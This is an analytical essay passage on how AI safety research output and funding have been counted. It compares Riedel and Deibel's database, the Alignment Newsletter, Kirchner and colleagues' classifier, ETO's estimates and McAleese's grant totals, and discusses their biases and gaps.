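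Riedel largely agreed and said that most of those DeepMind papers should probably be removed. For the time being, Riedel added the papers Steinhardt had named but expected to remove them at the next review because their motivation was too near-term.

Riedel also explained that "motivated" meant the topic was unusually likely to lead to results about the safety of transformative AI, not that the authors were altruistic. This differs slightly from asking whether someone would have written the paper anyway. An engineer who cares only about aircraft might choose a topic that turns out to be central to transformative AI. The paper would pass the test based on its topic but fail the other, because the engineer would have written it anyway.

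Steinhardt suggested including early papers that opened an important line of research, even if the link to transformative AI was indirect. Riedel liked the idea but could not tell from the abstracts which papers were important, and had no time to ask experts about hundreds of them. Following citations and checking researchers' personal pages had turned up too few new papers for the hours spent.

The bias is serious for anyone studying neural-network safety. A robustness paper was more likely to be included if one of its authors worked at a listed organisation, partly because Riedel and Deibel had asked those organisations for their papers and partly because an organisation's declared interest in safety made it easier to believe that safety had motivated the paper. The database therefore probably overstates the share of this work that came from DeepMind and OpenAI and understates the share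 from ordinary university departments.

### The fall in technical papers in 2020

Riedel and Deibel charted how many formal technical and meta safety papers the 17 organisations produced each year from 2016 to 2020, but gave exact numbers only for technical papers in 2019 and 2020. The five-year total of about 360 averages 72 papers a year across both categories. The year 2019 was above average, with 73 technical papers alone. Excluding the technical papers from 2019 and 2020 leaves about 237 papers, which cover technical safety from 2016 to 2018 and meta safety in all five years.

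The number of technical papers from safety organisations had been rising but fell by almost a third in 2020. *AI safety* (Juric, Sandic and Brcic, 2020), a statistical study of research on making AI beneficial to humans, found a significant increase in activity since 2015.

| Technical safety | 2019 | 2020 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal papers from the 17 safety organisations | 73 | 50 | −32% |
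| Formal papers from elsewhere | 19 | 32 | +68% |
| All formal papers | 92 | 82 | −11% |
| Formal papers and web posts | 125 | 161 | +29% |

Riedel and Deibel did not report the second row, which is the difference between the first and third. The number of technical safety papers fell at many organisations, including the four that had produced the most: CHAI, FHI, DeepMind and OpenAI. Riedel and Deibel found no similar fall in meta safety papers.

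Chance may explain some of the difference between years. If papers appeared independently and at a constant rate, two yearly counts would differ by at least as much as 73 and 50 about one time in 20, and by at least as much as 92 and 82 nearly half the time. Papers also tend to appear in batches, for instance when a conference accepts several from one group, so large differences are probably more common than this.

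Riedel and Deibel considered several other explanations but were not satisfied with any of them.

Late reporting may have lowered the count of recent papers, because an organisation may not hear about a researcher's new paper for months and a review article cannot list papers that came out after it did. Riedel and Deibel thought this effect might be large, but it should have reduced the count of meta safety papers too. Policy institutes might report their work sooner, since they publish many of their own reports. But that would not explain why the number of meta safety conference papers rose while technical conference papers fell, accounting for most of the technical decline.

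The increase in papers from elsewhere is also a problem for this explanation. Riedel and Deibel found such papers mainly through reviews, so delays in the reviews should have reduced their number, but it rose from 19 to 32. Some of the 32 may have come from safety organisations that had not yet reported them. If ten did, the organisations' total for 2020 would be 60 and the fall would be 18%. The number of formal papers from all sources would still have fallen from 92 to 82.

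It is not clear why the pandemic would have reduced technical conference papers while meta safety conference papers increased, since it disrupted people who wrote about policy as well as people who ran experiments. CSER and GPI, which did little technical work on AI, both spent much less than they had planned in 2019–20. Researchers must also have done much of the work in the 2020 papers before the first lockdowns.

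**A move to blog posts.** When web posts are included, the total rose by 29%, from 125 to 161, instead of falling. Riedel and Deibel did not specify whether these totals include posts and papers from all organisations or only the 17 safety organisations. The number of technical posts more than doubled either way, from 33 to 79 if the totals cover all organisations and from 52 to 111 if they cover only the 17.

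A post usually contains less research than a paper. If the totals cover all organisations, 2020 had 46 more posts and ten fewer papers, so the posts would make up for the missing papers if each contained a little over a fifth as much research. But Riedel and Deibel described their choice of web items as "pretty random". In the comments on the LessWrong version of their post, they counted 358 web items in the database, including 106 from the AI Alignment Forum, 38 from LessWrong and 17 from the Effective Altruism Forum. The increase in posts may only mean that they noticed more of them in 2020, while they were building the database.

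If technical researchers moved to blogging and policy researchers did not, that would explain why only technical papers fell in number. This is plausible because the AI Alignment Forum is mainly for technical work. However, Riedel and Deibel gave no yearly figures for meta safety posts, so their data can't be used to test this explanation.

Researchers may have moved from technical to meta safety, or technical work may have shifted outside the 17 organisations. The number of papers from elsewhere rose from 19 to 32, which fits the second possibility but does not explain why the overall number of formal technical papers fell. Riedel and Deibel did not think their data strongly supported either possibility.

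The growth of CSET could also have hidden a fall in meta safety. CSET, a policy think tank, is one of the 17 organisations, and 2020 was its first full year. If it published many more reports that year, the pandemic or late reporting could have reduced meta safety research elsewhere without lowering the total. The rise in conference papers would still need an explanation. Yearly counts for each organisation would help test whether CSET hid a fall, but Riedel and Deibel put off studying them until they understood the fall.

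They expected later versions of the database to cover 2020 better and advised readers to trust that year's numbers less than those for other years. A reader later asked whether they planned another update but got no reply.

### How the dating rule affects the counts

The fall is even harder to explain because Riedel and Deibel redated preprints when journals published them. If a journal published a 2017 preprint in 2020, they moved it from the 2017 count to the 2020 count, although nobody had done any new research.

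An invented field shows how the rule affects a whole series. Suppose that researchers post 60 preprints every year, and that journals and conferences publish half of them the following year and never publish the rest. At the end of 2020, the database would show these counts:

| | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preprints posted during the year | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
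| Moved to the next year on publication | −30 | −30 | −30 | −30 | 0 |
| Moved from the previous year on publication | +30 | +30 | +30 | +30 | +30 |
| Count at the end of 2020 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 90 |

The field's output is constant, but the count for 2020 is 50% higher than for any other year because none of its preprints have moved to a later year yet. A year later, the count for 2020 would fall from 90 to 60, and the count for 2021 would be 90.

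In the real database, the rule should have made 2020 look unusually productive. Riedel and Deibel did not estimate the size of this effect. If the rule raised the 2020 count by 10%, the comparable number of technical papers from safety organisations would be about 45 instead of 50, and the fall from 2019 would be 38% instead of 32%. Late reporting lowers the 2020 count, but it could explain some of the fall only if its effect were larger than the rule's.

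The rule can also make theoretical research look more recent than it was. Apart from blog posts, all of MIRI's 2020 papers in the database were preprints from several years earlier. Someone who took the 2020 count as new work would conclude that MIRI was still releasing new papers two years after it decided to keep most of its results private.

Riedel and Deibel kept the rule because otherwise they would have had to look up by hand when each published paper first appeared. They may not have applied it consistently, at least to the papers they rejected. One rejected paper is an unpublished preprint from October 2019 that the database lists under 2020.

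### Credit and citations

When several safety organisations contributed to a paper, Riedel and Deibel split the credit equally among them. A paper by researchers at CHAI and DeepMind counts as half a paper for each, even if five of its six authors work at DeepMind. An organisation with ten papers of its own and ten shared with one other organisation would have a total of 15. This method avoids counting any paper twice, whereas Larks usually credited a single organisation. Riedel and Deibel knew that the real contributions were rarely equal, but measuring them would have taken much more work.

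Only the 17 safety organisations could receive credit. If a CHAI student wrote a paper with four professors at universities not on the list, CHAI would get credit for the whole paper. Riedel and Deibel usually used affiliations and acknowledgements to determine which organisations had contributed, but in a few cases they added an organisation that told them it had probably supported an author, or removed one that said its support was very minor.

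The totals are a poor guide to some organisations' output. AI Impacts published much of its research on its own website, but Riedel and Deibel counted only the articles it featured there. AI Safety Camp's total includes papers from a separate programme for more experienced researchers, which had grown out of the camp.

Riedel and Deibel divided citations in the same way, so a joint paper with 100 citations gave two organisations 50 each. The totals were so unequal that Riedel and Deibel added enlarged charts to make the smaller totals visible. They also listed the most-cited technical and meta safety papers for each year, including work from outside the 17 organisations.

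The rankings mainly show which papers had a large audience. Papers on the edge of the field, such as those on driverless cars or on interpreting neural networks, interest many researchers who aren't especially concerned with transformative AI, so they can easily dominate the lists. Including or leaving out one such paper could change the top of a ranking. Steinhardt pointed out that the missing Hendrycks paper would have led the 2019 list by a wide margin. Riedel and Deibel themselves compared citations to Twitter, where the most discussed topics are not the most important.

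Citations are also hard to compare between years. Older papers have had longer to collect them, and the dating rule distorts the comparison further because a paper moved from 2017 to 2020 keeps the citations from those three years. Riedel and Deibel's software recorded only each paper's total, so the database cannot be used to compare papers by, for example, the citations they received in their first two years, which would be fairer.

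### Looking for the neural-network papers

The database puts all technical safety papers in a single category, which is its main limit for studying the effect of funding. If the field had produced 50 theoretical papers and 10 neural-network papers in one year, and the reverse in another, the database would show 60 technical papers for both years.

Riedel and Deibel hoped to add narrower categories such as transparency and alignment. These categories would help only a little, because a paper on alignment can be a theorem, an experiment or an essay. Someone would still have to read each paper, or at least its abstract, to pick out the neural-network safety papers. At five minutes each, 360 papers would take about 30 hours.

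The labelled examples fit the idea of a move from theory to experiments, but there are far too few of them to confirm it. Two of the 2016 papers are about how to design an agent's goals, one so that the agent has no reason to tamper with its reward signal and the other so that it has backup goals if the main ones fail. Neither abstract mentions an experiment. A 2018 paper reports tests of a way for a human teacher to overrule a learning system before it acts, and a 2020 paper describes training a system to play Atari games from demonstrations and people's preferences.

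*Whose Safety?* (2026) sorts papers from later years in a similar way. It puts agent foundations at 17.6% of safety papers in 2020 and 0.6% in 2025, though the 2020 share is probably based on only a few dozen papers. The series starts too late to show what happened when the first large grants arrived.

Relabelling the papers would not remove the bias towards robustness research from companies. Companies did not depend on grants, so a count that exaggerated their share of the papers would also make grants look less important.

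## The Alignment Newsletter and later counts made by software

The Alignment Newsletter covered many of the same papers as Riedel and Deibel, but it sorted them by subject, while they put every technical safety paper in one category. Rohin Shah, a researcher at CHAI, sent the first issue to himself and one test reader on 9 April 2018. A year later the newsletter had 889 subscribers. In *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective* (2019), Shah guessed that only 100 to 200 of them could be researchers in the field.

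A typical issue listed recent papers and blog posts, many with a summary and Shah's opinion. Shah told readers to think of him mainly as the keeper of a public spreadsheet of alignment papers, and of each issue as a list of changes to it. Each row gives an item's category, title, authors, publication year and newsletter issue. The categories include adversarial examples and agent foundations, so a reader could easily count the rows in each category by year to look for a shift from theory to neural networks.

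Such a count would partly measure what Shah and his co-writers chose to read. Shah admitted that he often left out good work on agent foundations because he found it hard to understand. Dan Hendrycks, one of two writers who joined in the first year, concentrated on robustness. The newsletter therefore had an expert on one kind of neural-network research but nobody as interested in MIRI's mathematics.

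The rows also do not correspond one to one with papers. In 2019 a group at MIT argued that adversarial examples often exploit real patterns in the data that people do not notice. The online journal *Distill* published six responses, and each has its own row, so one paper and the discussion of it fill seven rows. A blog post about a paper the newsletter had already covered can also get a row.

### A more selective editor

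In 2019, Shah expected research to grow faster than he could read it, leaving him to cover a shrinking share of it. Two years later, in *Alignment Newsletter Three Year Retrospective*, he confirmed that he was summarising fewer articles per issue even though the field was producing more.

The main reason was that Shah's views on alignment had settled, not that he lacked time. He had begun to choose articles partly by how well they fitted those views, and he wrote that other researchers "would likely pick quite a different set". He also wrote longer explanations and sometimes gave a whole issue to one subject.

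Counting the newsletter's summaries could give a misleading picture of the field's growth. If an editor covered 20 of 40 relevant papers one year and 15 of 60 the next, the count would fall by a quarter even though the number of relevant papers rose by half.

The newsletter's frequency also varied. By the second retrospective, Shah had published 145 issues, rather than the 157 he would have expected from a weekly schedule. He had forgotten that it came out every two weeks in the summer of 2019. It slowed further after 2021. The latest episode of the Alignment Newsletter podcast covers issue 173, from July 2022, so about 28 issues came out in the 15 months after the retrospective.

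Counting every row in the spreadsheet would be safer than counting summaries, because Shah planned to keep adding links to papers that he had no time to summarise. But he could only add papers he had noticed. In 2019 he found them through blogs, other newsletters, Twitter and a website that recommended new preprints, and he complained that the last two were getting worse.

In *AN #130 A new AI x-risk podcast and reviews of the field*, Shah recommended Larks's 2020 review and noted that it had "many papers that were never covered in this newsletter". Much of the difference was probably because Shah concentrated on technical alignment, while Larks also covered a good deal of forecasting, strategy and policy.

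### Kirchner and colleagues' collection

Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding AI alignment research*, gathered a much larger body of writing and used software to sort it. Their collection has about 6,060 texts on alignment:

| Type of text | Number |
|---|---|
| Alignment Forum posts | 2,138 |
| Posts from blogs and personal websites | 1,326 |
| Preprints on arXiv | 707 |
| Wiki entries | 582 |
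| Transcripts of talks and interviews | 494 |
| Alignment Newsletter summaries | 420 |
| Papers published elsewhere | 372 |
| Books | 23 |

They limited their main analysis to the Alignment Forum and arXiv, a preprint server, because these two sources were large and consistently formatted.

The researchers began their collection of arXiv papers with Riedel and Deibel's bibliography, then added papers from Larks's 2021 review, the newsletter, a reading list by Victoria Krakovna of DeepMind, and their own searches. The collection therefore inherited many of the earlier compilers' choices, so any agreement with the bibliography about which papers belong to the field is not independent confirmation.

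Kirchner and colleagues studied the years from 2012 to 2022 and found that output grew after 2017 from fewer than 20 articles a year to more than 400. Part of this growth reflects a change in where people published. The Alignment Forum opened only in 2018, and researchers at MIRI and elsewhere had previously posted similar work on other sites. The starting figure also looks low, since FLI credited its grant recipients alone with 33 papers in 2017, though some of those may not have been on arXiv or may not have counted as alignment research.

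### A fall that came from the method

At first, the counts showed Alignment Forum posts still increasing but arXiv papers dropping sharply after 2019. Kirchner and colleagues suspected that they had missed recent papers, because the bibliography they started from dated from 2020.

To test this, they trained a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories. They used a language model called SPECTER to turn each paper's title and abstract into a list of 768 numbers, so that papers on similar subjects would have similar numbers. The classifier then learned to separate the 707 alignment papers from 1,679 other papers that the alignment papers cited. It gave each new paper a score between 0% and 100%.

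The classifier scored 0.75 on a standard measure called AUC. Given one random paper from each group, it would score the alignment paper higher about three times out of four, compared with half the time for guessing. The test was fairly hard because papers that alignment researchers cite often resemble their own, but the classifier easily rejected papers on quantum physics.

Kirchner and colleagues then scored every paper in arXiv's artificial intelligence section and accepted those above 75%. This added 4,621 papers, more than six times the number in the original list. With these papers included, the fall disappeared, and arXiv papers increased about as fast as forum posts.

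This result gives some support to the idea that Riedel and Deibel's list of technical papers for 2020 was incomplete, which could explain the fall in their count that year. The support is weak because the classifier accepted papers from anyone, whereas the steepest fall was among 17 safety organisations.

It is also unclear how many of the 4,621 papers are about alignment. Kirchner and colleagues chose the 75% threshold after looking at forum posts' scores and reading some of the papers, but did not report how many of the accepted papers were misclassified. A classifier that often confuses alignment papers with the papers they cite could easily accept a lot of ordinary AI research. If it did, some of the measured growth came from growth in AI research generally.

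### The five clusters

Kirchner and colleagues also grouped the articles by subject using k-means, a method that divides items into a chosen number of clusters so that each item is close to the centre of its own cluster. They chose five clusters, looked at who had written most in each, and then named them.

| Cluster | Articles | Main subject | More common on | Most prolific author |
|---|---|---|---|---|
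| Agent alignment | 567 | Systems that act in an environment | arXiv | Sergey Levine (55) |
| Alignment foundations | 988 | Formal and conceptual groundwork | Alignment Forum | Stuart Armstrong (154) |
| Tool alignment | 593 | Systems that turn an input into an output, such as language models | arXiv | Jacob Steinhardt (20) |
| AI governance | 383 | Politics, economics and ethics of advanced AI | Alignment Forum | Daniel Kokotajlo (21) |
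| Value alignment | 670 | Learning and respecting human preferences | Alignment Forum | Stuart Armstrong (54) |

The clusters contain 3,201 articles, 356 more than the forum posts and original arXiv papers together. Kirchner and colleagues did not explain the difference.

They charted each cluster's output by year but printed no yearly totals. They described alignment foundations as the origin of the field, with other subfields emerging over time. This fits the idea that the field moved from theory to experiments, though foundations was still the largest cluster in 2022.

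Tool alignment and agent alignment are the clusters closest to neural-network safety. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) lists interpretability and the alignment of large language models as typical of tool alignment, and safe reinforcement learning and reward learning as typical of agent alignment. Together they contain 1,160 articles, 36% of the total.

That is only a rough guide to the number of neural-network safety papers. Kirchner and colleagues warned that articles in the same cluster may use different methods, so a theorem about reward learning could be grouped with an experiment on it. An experiment on learning human preferences could also have ended up in the value alignment cluster. Levine, a robotics researcher at Berkeley, has published widely on reinforcement learning, so his 55 articles probably include many that had little to do with catastrophic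 risk.

### Papers read by language models

By 2026 language models were cheap enough to use for reading thousands of papers. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020*, by a former trader writing as Corm, describes using Claude, Anthropic's language model, to build a database of nearly 4,000 papers.

Corm first asked Claude to find as many safety papers and lists of safety papers as it could, which produced about 350. The next step was to collect every paper that cited at least three of them, about 8,000. Claude then read the roughly 3,000 that it confidently classified as AI safety. For each paper, it wrote a summary and recorded the authors, the year and subject tags such as adversarial robustness.

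Corm was certain that papers were missing, especially from 2020 and 2021. The method makes this likely, because papers cite earlier work. Suppose 50 of the 350 starting papers had appeared by the end of 2020. A paper from that year could qualify only by citing three of those 50, while a paper from 2025 could cite any three of nearly 350. The database would show growth even if the field had published the same number of papers every year.

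The database also has little work published outside arXiv. When a reader suggested the journal *Distill*, Corm found that the database had nothing from it. *Distill* had published "Thread: Circuits", the project that Riedel and Deibel rejected.

Claude also scored each paper for novelty, applicability and the amount of computing it required. The computing score is unusually relevant to whether research had to wait for money, since it could help separate expensive experiments from cheap ones. But Corm advised readers not to rely heavily on the scores, and the database starts too late to cover the arrival of the first large funders.

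A second project, *How much of ML research is about AI safety* (2026), avoids the problem with citations by covering every paper accepted by three leading machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, from 2019 to 2026, except those from NeurIPS 2026, which had not yet taken place. Based on titles and abstracts, the language model DeepSeek V4 Flash classified 2,328 of the 55,794 papers as AI safety.

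| | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety papers | 9 | 26 | 31 | 48 | 101 | 370 | 744 | 999 |
| Share of accepted papers | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 1.0% | 1.5% | 4.2% | 6.1% | 8.3% |

Only 114 of the papers, about 5%, date from before 2023. Adversarial robustness was the most common subject from 2020 to 2022, after which interpretability overtook it.

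Agent foundations makes up 27 of the 2,328 papers (1%), while alignment foundations makes up 31% of Kirchner and colleagues' articles. The two categories are not identical, and the conference papers are mostly more recent, but much of the gap probably comes from the choice of publications. Researchers working on foundations mostly wrote forum posts, so a count limited to machine-learning conferences would have made their work look rare even when it was common.

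The conference project also searched the papers for links to safety organisations and funders. It found such links for five of the nine safety papers from 2019, but for only 150 of the 954 from 2026 with full text available. These figures are minimums, since the search probably missed about a tenth of the affiliations. Acknowledgement of a grant does not prove that the paper depended on it.

### The Observatory's counts

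The largest totals come from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at CSET. ETO has published three versions of its count of AI safety articles in English, each covering six years:

| Version | Years | Articles | Share with American authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, 2024 | 2017–2022 | About 30,000 | 40% |
| Second, 2025 | 2018–2023 | About 45,000 | 30% |
| Latest, 2026 | 2019–2024 | About 56,000 | 21% |

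The first row comes from ETO's *The state of global AI safety research*. The latest total is an estimate from ETO's AI safety page, which lists 11,829 articles with American authors, or 21% of all the articles.

Joining the versions into one long series would be risky. According to the second version, Americans wrote or co-wrote about 13,500 articles from 2018 to 2023. The latest version drops 2018 and adds 2024. American output grew by 66% between 2019 and 2024, so the change of years should have raised the American total, but the total fell by about 1,700. ETO must have changed something else as well. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* mentions better information about where authors work and a revised classification of research fields.

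ETO's totals are so large because its definition is broad. ETO's *How we define AI safety tools* defines safety research as work that helps AI systems do what they are meant to do in real-world use, with few harmful side effects. This includes robustness, bias, explainability and the testing of deployed systems. A paper on whether a credit-scoring program discriminates against some applicants would qualify, regardless of its authors' views on catastrophic risk.

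In other ways the definition is narrower than Riedel and Deibel's. It normally excludes research agendas, and policy research and papers that mainly reframe a problem are less likely to qualify. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* is largely a research agenda, so it might not count. Much of MIRI's mathematics might not qualify either, because the definition requires a direct connection to the safety of deployed systems.

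The resulting field is so different that the ten companies with the most articles from 2019 to 2024 include IBM, Amazon and Robert Bosch, a German maker of car parts, but not OpenAI.

CSET staff labelled a sample of articles because ETO could not ask people to read every one. ETO then wrote simple rules, many based on keywords, to predict those labels. It kept the rules that were right at least 74% of the time when they marked an article as relevant, and used them to label a larger set of articles. It then trained a classifier on these rough labels and ran it on all the English-language AI articles in its database.

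The rules could use an article's year of publication as a clue. If they treated recent articles as more likely to concern safety, the classifier may have learned to associate the vocabulary of recent papers with safety, and the count would exaggerate growth. ETO did not report how much weight the year had. It describes all its safety figures as estimates.

### Totals for 2019 and 2020

Only some of the sources give figures for single years. The table compares those that do, with an estimate for ETO.

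| Count | Main test | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety papers at three conferences | Topic, judged by a language model | 9 | 26 |
| Riedel and Deibel, technical papers from 17 safety organisations | Motive | 73 | 50 |
| Riedel and Deibel, all formal technical papers | Motive | 92 | 82 |
| Riedel and Deibel, with web posts | Motive | 125 | 161 |
| ETO, first version | Broad topic, with help from keywords | About 5,200 | About 5,200 |

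The ETO figure is an average for 2018 to 2021. DailyAI's *Just 2% of AI research is looking at safety* (2024) gives about 1,800 articles for 2017 and just over 7,000 for 2022. Subtracting these from the six-year total of 30,000 leaves roughly 21,000 for 2018 to 2021. The true figure was probably lower in 2019 than in 2020 because the field was growing.

ETO's estimate for 2020 is more than 60 times Riedel and Deibel's count of 82 formal papers, a gap too large for missed papers to explain. Riedel and Deibel judged papers by motive, whereas ETO classified articles only by topic. ETO therefore counted a lot of research on robustness, fairness and explainability that would fail Riedel and Deibel's test.

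The conference count is small for a different reason. Like ETO, it classifies papers by topic, but it has separate classes for fairness and for reliability and explanation, and it does not count papers in those classes as safety. The project describes the boundaries between classes as fuzzy, so a different prompt could have moved many papers from one class to another. The count also omits all work published elsewhere, including journal articles, preprints, workshop papers and blog posts.

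Riedel and Deibel's method of finding papers favoured safety organisations, and Riedel thought it covered small ones especially well because they tended to answer emails. The conference project did not have this bias, because its software read every accepted paper.

The sources differ on whether output rose or fell between 2019 and 2020. The conference count nearly tripled, while Riedel and Deibel's count fell if web posts are excluded but rose if they are included. The conference figures are so small that a dozen papers account for most of the increase, and the conferences also accepted 36% more papers overall in 2020. Anyone who had only one of these sources could reach a confident and possibly wrong conclusion about that year.

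### Which counts reach back far enough

Finding out whether money came before neural-network safety papers requires counts from before 2018, preferably from before the first large grants of 2015 and 2016. Most of the newer sources start too late. Shah's spreadsheet had no content from before 2018 when he wrote his first retrospective, the conference count begins in 2019, and Corm's database begins in 2020.

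ETO's first version starts in 2017 and its latest in 2019, so neither has figures from before the grants. The first version also mostly measures research that did not depend on donors worried about catastrophe, but it could still be useful as a comparison. If neural-network papers in the narrow field grew no faster than the broader research on robustness and fairness, grants would be a less convincing explanation for their growth.

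Kirchner and colleagues' collection is the most promising later source, because it covers the years from 2012 and separates the work by subject. They published the data, so someone could repeat the clustering and count the articles on agent and tool alignment for each year. Since arXiv records when each preprint first appeared, this count could avoid the errors that Riedel and Deibel introduced by redating published papers. It would be best to run the count twice, once with the 707 papers that people selected and once with the classifier's additions, because the first list is weak after 2019 and the second, though it treats every year alike, probably contains much more ordinary AI research.

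## Where the spending figures agree and differ

No source gives the field's spending for every year from 2014 to 2020. Farquhar's estimate ends with a forecast for 2017, and Larks's reviews contain too few budgets before 2018 to be worth adding up. Grant databases cover the whole period but record commitments. Three later estimates fill some of the gaps:

- 80,000 Hours' *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (2021), from a charity that gives career advice, puts funding for AI risk at $40m in 2019.
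- Toby Ord, a philosopher at FHI, estimated in his book *The Precipice* (2020) that the world spent between $10m and $50m on reducing AI risk in 2020.
- Stephen McAleese's *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* (2023) adds up grants from the field's main funders by year.

The table below gives figures in millions of dollars. S means spending, C means commitment and F means forecast. S/F marks spending that an organisation reported before the year ended.

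| $ million | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farquhar, whole field | 1.75 S | 3.28 S | 6.56 S | 9.09 or 10.5 F | – | – | – |
| MIRI | 0.95 S | 1.65 S | 1.75 S/F | 1.90 S/F | 3.75 S | 6.05 S | 7.50 S |
| Larks, six organisations | – | – | – | – | 6.8 S | 11.2 S | 12.0 S |
| Larks, nine organisations | – | – | – | – | – | 14.8 S | 15.2 S/F |
| Timelines Wiki, Open Philanthropy by award date | – | 1.2 C | 6.6 C | 40.4 C | 1.1 C | 61.4 C | 11.6 C |
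| Timelines Wiki, spread over terms | – | 1.2 C | 1.5 C | 16.4 C | 13.4 C | 26.6 C | 21.7 C |
| McAleese, main funders | 0 C | 1.2 C | 6.6 C | 43.2 C | 4.3 C | 63.8 C | 19.6 C |
| 80,000 Hours | – | – | – | – | – | 40 C | – |
| Ord | – | – | – | – | – | – | 10 to 50 S |

The six organisations are MIRI, CHAI, Ought, the Center on Long-Term Risk, GCRI and AI Impacts.

Farquhar and McAleese both arrive at $6.56m for 2016 by coincidence. Most of McAleese's figure is the $5.6m that Open Philanthropy promised CHAI that August. Farquhar estimated that CHAI spent only $0.05m in 2016, and most of his total is for organisations that received nothing from Open Philanthropy that year.

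The $40m estimate for 2019 describes a typical year in the late 2010s better than it describes 2019, because 80,000 Hours averaged Open Philanthropy's grants from 2017 to 2019. It then added part of a guessed $30m a year from other donors. The grants of $30m to OpenAI and $55m to CSET contribute about $28m a year to the average. Without them, the estimate would be about $12m.

80,000 Hours also valued the work of about 430 people at $100,000 each, or $43m, though it warned that the value per person could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. Adding the $43m to the $40m would not give a better estimate of spending, since grants presumably paid some of those people's salaries.

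### Adding up the charity budgets

Larks's 2020 review gives dollar spending for nine organisations that did or supported research. They are the six above plus BERI, AI Safety Camp and Convergence, a small group that studies strategy for reducing catastrophic risks. Together they spent $14.8m in 2019 and $15.2m in 2020, a 3% increase.

MIRI accounts for 41% of the 2019 sum and 49% of the 2020 sum. Its spending rose by $1.45m between the two years, while the combined spending of the other eight organisations fell 12%, from $8.7m to $7.7m. The total therefore rose slightly even though almost every other organisation spent less. AI Safety Camp and Convergence barely affect the total, since they spent $24,000 between them in 2020.

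CSER and GPI, which reported in pounds, together spent £1.40m in 2018–19 and £1.70m in 2019–20. Including them at $1.28 to the pound would raise the totals to about $16.6m and $17.4m, and the increase between the two years to 5%. Much of their spending went to work on subjects other than AI safety.

Some of the $3.5m listed for BERI in 2019 and the $3.12m in 2020 may be counted twice, because BERI exists to help researchers elsewhere, mainly at FHI, CSER and CHAI. If BERI gives a group cash and the group spends it, both report the money as spending. This probably happened with the $600,000 that BERI gave MIRI in 2019. If BERI instead employs an engineer who works at CHAI, the salary should appear only in BERI's accounts, unless CHAI also includes the salary in the figure it gives to Larks.

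This sum excludes FHI's own budget, so BERI's work for FHI cannot be counted twice. Leaving BERI out completely would remove some real spending, so the totals without it, $11.3m for 2019 and $12.1m for 2020, are lower limits.

The figures for AI Impacts and MIRI may also overlap. AI Impacts had separate funding, but it was formally a MIRI project and MIRI managed its finances. Even if MIRI's figures included all of AI Impacts' spending, the total for either year would be only about $0.3m too high.

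The missing organisations affect the total much more than the overlaps do. FHI's three-year grant from Open Philanthropy comes to about $4.5m a year, and CSET's grant comes to $11m a year if spent evenly. Adding both annual amounts to the nine budgets would double the 2020 total to about $31m.

Any figure for DeepMind and OpenAI is a guess. McAleese later estimated that a safety researcher cost $400,000 a year at DeepMind and $600,000 at OpenAI. He doubled typical salaries to get these figures, because total expenses were 1.6 times wages at MIRI and 3.3 times wages at Redwood Research, a newer nonprofit. If each company had ten safety researchers in 2020, the two teams would have cost $10m in total at those rates.

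Including the two British institutes as well would bring the 2020 total to about $43m. Ord's range is wide enough to include both this figure and the $15.2m from the nine budgets alone, so it doesn't show which is more accurate.

### Why the grants and the budgets do not match

McAleese's $19.6m in grants for 2020 looks fairly close to the $15.2m in budgets, but this is probably a coincidence. In 2019, the two totals were $49m apart because of CSET's grant. Without it, grants came to only $8.8m, which is $6m less than the nine organisations spent.

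The grants and the budgets cover different periods. MIRI's $7.7m grant makes up 39% of McAleese's 2020 total but was meant to last two years. CHAI funded about half of its 2020 spending with earlier grants.

The grants and budgets also cover different recipients and donors. The grants include fellowships for doctoral students, and awards to universities and individuals that are not among Larks's nine organisations. The budgets include donations made directly to a charity, which are not in the main funders' databases. Adding the grants to the budgets would count some money twice and still leave some out.

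*A genealogy of AI safety* plots organisations' budgets, launch pledges and field-wide estimates on a separate chart and does not add them to grants. Open Philanthropy's individual grants in the paper's table add up to $176.8m, while the foundation's yearly totals add up to about $304.5m, and neither figure is a correction of the other.

### McAleese's compilation

To help people find funding for AI safety work, McAleese first estimated how much there was. He took most of his data from the grant databases of Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund. He included only work on risks from very advanced AI, which left out research on subjects such as privacy and unemployment. Because Open Philanthropy also gave money to the Long-Term Future Fund, he subtracted those grants to avoid counting them twice.

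The chart shows commitments by date of award, though he described it as showing spending. The yearly totals in the table above come from a reader's comment on his post.

The compilation leaves out smaller funds, individual donors, academic grants and what companies spent on their own teams. Some of these gaps are large for the early years. The 2014 total is zero, although MIRI and FHI spent $1.75m that year. The 2015 total is $1,186,000, exactly what Open Philanthropy contributed to FLI's grant competition, so it cannot include Elon Musk's $10m gift. McAleese lists that gift elsewhere in the post.

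McAleese put the missing academic funding for 2023 between $220,000 and $64m. The low figure covers only academics with ties to effective altruism, and the high one includes other university research on related problems. His conservative guess was about $1m in a normal year.

The 2018 total is also missing the $13.4m grant to FHI, probably because Open Philanthropy had not listed it under AI risk. If the grant were included in full, the 2018 total would be $17.7m instead of $4.3m, and the fall from 2017 would be 59% instead of 90%.

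One of McAleese's readers thought he had defined AI safety too broadly, and wanted to keep the term for a branch of research and development and the activities that support it. This reader would have called the wider effort, including research on governance, "AI risk mitigation". The narrower definition would change the totals only modestly for most years before 2021, but it would probably exclude CSET's $55m. Another reader asked why the funders Longview Philanthropy and Founders Pledge were missing. McAleese answered that Longview was smaller and got much of its money from Open Philanthropy, and that Founders Pledge's donations did not seem very relevant.

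The reader who listed the yearly totals was trying to correct the chart's trend line, a moving average that mixes each year's grants with those of earlier years so that one large award does not dominate. McAleese had given the current year a weight of only 0.33, and he raised it to 0.4 after the comment. When the new weight is applied to the totals from 2014 onward, the average falls by 31% in 2018 and 17% in 2020, compared with falls of 90% and 69% in the totals themselves. The method is convenient but crude because it treats a one-year grant and a five-year grant the same way.

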